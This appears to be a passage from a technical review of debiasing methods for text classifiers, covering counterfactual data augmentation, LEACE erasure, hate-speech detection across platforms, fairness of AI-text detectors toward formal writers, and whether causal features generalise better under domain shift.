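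SNLI is an older collection of sentence pairs based on photo captions, so accuracy on it shows how well a classifier handles data from a new source. Accuracy was 80.1% with ordinary training and 80.0% with the same debiasing method. The method therefore made almost no difference when only the source changed, although it helped a great deal on data where the shortcut failed.

Using LEACE to erase the directions linked to the shortcuts did worse, lowering BERT's accuracy by about 15 points on MultiNLI and to 62.6% on SNLI. As in Joshi and colleagues' test of erasing word overlap, the erased directions probably also carried real evidence. RoBERTa lost far less accuracy, falling from 84.3% to 82.3% on SNLI.

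*Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective* (Zhou and Zhu, 2024) also retrains only the last layer, but without naming any shortcuts. Its method separates the representation into independent features and trains the classifier to rely on those that are both necessary and sufficient for the correct prediction. It also gives more weight to the kinds of example that the first model misclassified. On four tasks, including Civil Comments, it usually beat other methods that need no group labels.

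The necessity and sufficiency scores come from the classifier's own outputs, so a spurious feature can also score highly if the classifier relies on it. Telling causal features from spurious ones therefore depends largely on the extra weight given to misclassified examples.

### Counterfactuals that change the label

Counterfactual data augmentation changes the group mentioned in a text and keeps the label. Another approach changes the label by editing only the words that determine it, to show a classifier which words matter. *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* (Wang and Culotta, 2020) describes how Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020) paid crowdworkers to reverse the sentiment of about 2,500 film reviews with as few edits as possible.

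Wang and Culotta give an example from book reviews. "This was a free book that sounded boring to me" is negative, and a classifier may learn to associate "free" with negative reviews. Changing "boring" to "interesting" makes the sentence positive, so across the two versions "free" appears once with each label. The same would happen to "she" or "gay" in a text if an editor reversed its label by changing other words.

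One method edits reviews automatically by finding words that seem to determine the label and replacing them with antonyms. An ordinary classifier lost between 10 and 37 points of accuracy on reviews that people had edited to reverse their sentiment. Adding the automatic edits to the training data raised accuracy on those reviews by 12 to 25 points. The edited reviews had the same topics and sources as the originals, so this is strong evidence about changes in correlations but not about changes in source.

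Evidence on how well debiased classifiers perform on data from new sources is mixed. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) reports that adding edited sentence pairs to a training set of ordinary ones improved accuracy on other datasets, but no more than adding a similar number of ordinary pairs. The edited pairs also sometimes made models less robust on deliberately difficult examples.

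*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) offers the explanation that editing some of the real evidence for a label makes the rest look spurious. Suppose every editor reverses the label of "The two children are eating something" by changing "eating" to "drinking". Changing the number of children would matter just as much, but "two" appears equally often with both labels in these data, so a model trained on them learns to ignore it.

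One proof uses a linear model in which the label shifts the average of both the robust features, whose link to the label is stable, and the spurious ones. In this model, training on edited data recovers the ideal classifier if the edits change all the robust features, but gives a worse result than training without edits if they change too few. When the robust and spurious features are equally strong overall, and the edits cover a quarter of the robust signal's squared strength, the mean squared difference from the ideal classifier's output is 0.30, compared with 0.17 without edits.

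Joshi and He found that training RoBERTa on insertions, such as "the *tall* man is digging", made it more accurate on new insertions but less accurate on edits that changed a negation. They used 1,400 SNLI training examples, half of them insertions. The model scored 79.3% on new insertions and 55.0% on negation edits, while a model trained on ordinary examples scored 74.9% and 69.3%.

Models trained on SNLI were tested on MultiNLI, whose text comes from different sources. BERT scored 60.2% after training on edited data and 59.7% after training on the same amount of ordinary data, while RoBERTa scored 70.0% and 73.8%, respectively. Edited data helped only when there were fewer than about 2,000 training examples. For a training set of fixed size, accuracy rose as the edits became more varied.

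Editing can also strengthen a spurious correlation. The crowdworkers often inserted words like "not" to create a contradiction, which made negation a better predictor of contradiction. On pairs that contain a negation word but no contradiction, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 55.7%.

The quickest way to make a hateful post harmless is often to replace the group it attacks, so a model trained on many such edits may learn that the group term is what makes a post hateful. *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* (2022) found that sexism and hate speech detectors trained on edited posts wrongly flagged more harmless uses of gender and identity terms than detectors trained on the original posts. Using a more varied set of edits reduced the problem.

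People may be a poor source of varied edits. In *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022), a language model rewrote film reviews to reverse their sentiment, changing them more freely than human editors had. Classifiers trained on these rewrites were more accurate on most datasets from other sources than classifiers trained on the human-edited reviews. Training on the human edits gave higher accuracy only on other human-edited reviews.

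### Hate speech across platforms

Few studies debias a classifier for group terms and then test it on another platform. Ramponi and Tonelli (2022) come closest in *Features or Spurious Artifacts?* They examined which words hate speech classifiers rely on too heavily in English data from four platforms, and separated spurious identity terms from other spurious words. They treated the two kinds of word separately in debiasing because an identity term may be a useful feature on one platform but an artefact of data collection on another.

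Masking the spurious words, a simple method close to blindness, worked well for fairness. Robustness across platforms was harder to achieve, both by treating these words and with more general methods. Ramponi and Tonelli conclude that making a classifier both fair and robust requires treating different spurious words differently.

This fits the results on sentence pairs. Removing a shortcut fixes the errors that the shortcut causes, but data from a new platform also has unfamiliar insults, topics and labelling rules. Masking identity terms gives the classifier no information about these.

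### When the unfair feature is the one that transfers

Debiasing could harm performance on data from new sources if the feature behind the unfairness were also the evidence that is most stable across sources. Smirnov (2026), in *Amplifying, Not Learning*, found such a conflict in classifiers that try to tell AI-written text from human writing. The affected group there is people who write fluent, formal prose, so it is defined by writing style rather than gender or race.

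These detectors rely heavily on how predictable a text is, and both language models and careful human writers tend to write predictable text. One detector gave the median formal essay by a native English speaker a 99.5% chance of being AI-written, but gave text from a language model set to choose its words more randomly only a 10.5% chance.

In Smirnov's study of an AI-text detector, a new source is a new generator, meaning the language model that wrote the text. Smirnov split the detector's internal signal into two parts. The first, the text's predictability, which the network could already represent before it was trained as a detector, gave an AUC of 0.72 to 0.86 on new generators. The second, which the network learned during detector training, gave only 0.55 to 0.60, little better than chance. When Smirnov compared human and AI texts that the network represented as equally predictable,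 the AUC on new generators fell from 0.85 to 0.58.

The part that generalises also flags formal human writing. When one detector was set to catch 90% of the text from new generators, it flagged 69% of formal human writing from another collection. This trade-off is much milder when the texts come from familiar sources.

Smirnov also plotted fairness to formal writers against performance on new generators for 56 published detectors and found a rank correlation of −0.85, with no detector good at both. This probably overstates the conflict between the two measures, because the analysis left out 20 detectors that were weak on both. Excluding such cases tends to produce a negative correlation even between unrelated quantities.

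The attempts to remove the bias are stronger evidence. They failed in two ways:

- Erasure kept the ability to detect new generators but didn't remove the unfairness. LEACE reduced the linear signal for predictability from 5.0 to almost zero, yet false alarms on formal essays rose by 10.7 points. The network presumably still represented predictability in a form that a linear eraser doesn't reach.
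- Adversarial training and penalties on the correlation with predictability damaged detection and still didn't remove the unfairness. With adversarial training, performance on text from other language models fell from 0.76 to 0.16, while false alarms on newspaper articles rose from 21% to 32%.

The correlation penalty seems to have targeted the wrong relationship. It removes the link between predictability and score among texts of the same kind, but formal essays score higher overall than informal writing. The penalty can leave that difference in place, and in one test the difference grew.

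IRM and similar methods also failed, because they select features that work across generators, and the feature that does so is the text's predictability. With one network, the false alarm rate on formal essays fell only from 4.6% to 4.0%. With another, detection of text from new generators collapsed, and with a third, the false alarm rate on newspaper articles rose from 34% to 77%.

Adding labelled examples of formal human writing to the training data did help, but only for the population that supplied the examples, and it could raise false alarms for others. Developers would therefore need labelled examples from every kind of writer they want to protect.

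This result can't be extended to gender and race without further evidence. False alarms were close to zero on texts in non-standard dialects, and Smirnov could protect non-native writers without labelled examples from them. Removing a direction only redistributed the errors in AI detection, but the same method reduced gender bias in occupation classifiers on all three networks tested. A pronoun in a biography adds only weak evidence about the occupation, whereas predictability is most of the evidence a detector has when the text comes from a new generator.

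### Whether causal features generalise better

The third premise also depends on the assumption that a classifier needs causal information to perform well on new data. The usual argument is that causal relationships still hold when circumstances change, while mere correlations may not. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this on 16 tasks with tabular data, such as predicting income, diabetes or hospital deaths from a person's records. Each dataset covered several domains, so they could train models on some and test them on others.

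One study compared models trained on every feature with models trained only on causal features, across 16 tasks. Each task had a strict set of features that almost certainly influence the outcome, and a larger set that arguably does. For diabetes, the strict set contained 4 of 25 features, including sex and education. In all 16 tasks, the models with every feature were more accurate than the causal ones, both in the original domains and in new ones. They also lost no more accuracy than the causal models when the domain changed. Even adding consequences of the outcome, such as high blood pressure for diabetes, improved accuracy in new domains. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) and other causal training methods did no better than ordinary models restricted to causal features.

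Nastl and Hardt don't think this refutes the theory. The theory is that causal features give the lowest worst-case error when the other features can change without limit, provided the data include every cause of the outcome. Real shifts are usually milder, and real datasets are incomplete.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, looked at the three tasks with the largest gaps. Many of the supposedly causal features had the least stable links to the outcome, while many non-causal ones hardly changed, so it is unsurprising that using everything worked better. They illustrate the point with simulated data in which

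y = ax + s(b · r) + noise.

Here x is the causal feature, r is a set of non-causal features, and s is the strength of the link between r and the outcome. In training, s is 1. On new data, a model with all the features still predicts as if s were 1, while a model with only x predicts as if s were 0. If x and r are independent and each has an average of zero, and B is the variance of b · r, the squared error beyond the noise is (1 − s)²B for the first model and s²B for the second.

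| Strength s in new data | All features | Causal feature only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 0 | B |
| 0.5 | 0.25B | 0.25B |
| 0 (link gone) | B | 0 |
| −1 (link reversed) | 4B | B |

Dropping the non-causal features helps only if their link to the outcome falls below half its original strength. By the same reasoning, removing "she" from an occupation classifier should help on data where the gender balance has changed a lot, and do slight harm where it has hardly changed. Adragna and colleagues reversed the link completely, which is the case most favourable to debiasing.

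In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) attribute the result to confounders that the data don't record. For instance, whether a household receives food stamps depends partly on rules that differ between US states. When such hidden factors change between domains, the link between a cause and its effect can look different. In one of their simulations, the outcome rose with a feature within every domain, but a model trained on the pooled data learned that the outcome fell as the feature rose. Models trained with IRM and Group DRO learned the same wrong relationship. Adding a non-causal feature that carried information about the hidden factor improved predictions in new domains.

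A group term could play this role in toxicity data. In the earlier example of forums with stricter raters, the word "gay" is a clue to which standard applies, and a classifier that ignores the word loses that clue. Reddy and colleagues restrict their advice to settings where the information about the domain isn't sensitive, because using sensitive information can lead to unfair predictions. The clue also depends on the link between the word and the forum, which may not exist on a new platform.

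A causal group feature can be just as unstable. Nastl and Hardt classed race as a cause of income, and Machlanski and colleagues point out that its link to income was among those that changed most between domains. Even where group membership has a real effect, the effect size a classifier learns in one place may be wrong in another.
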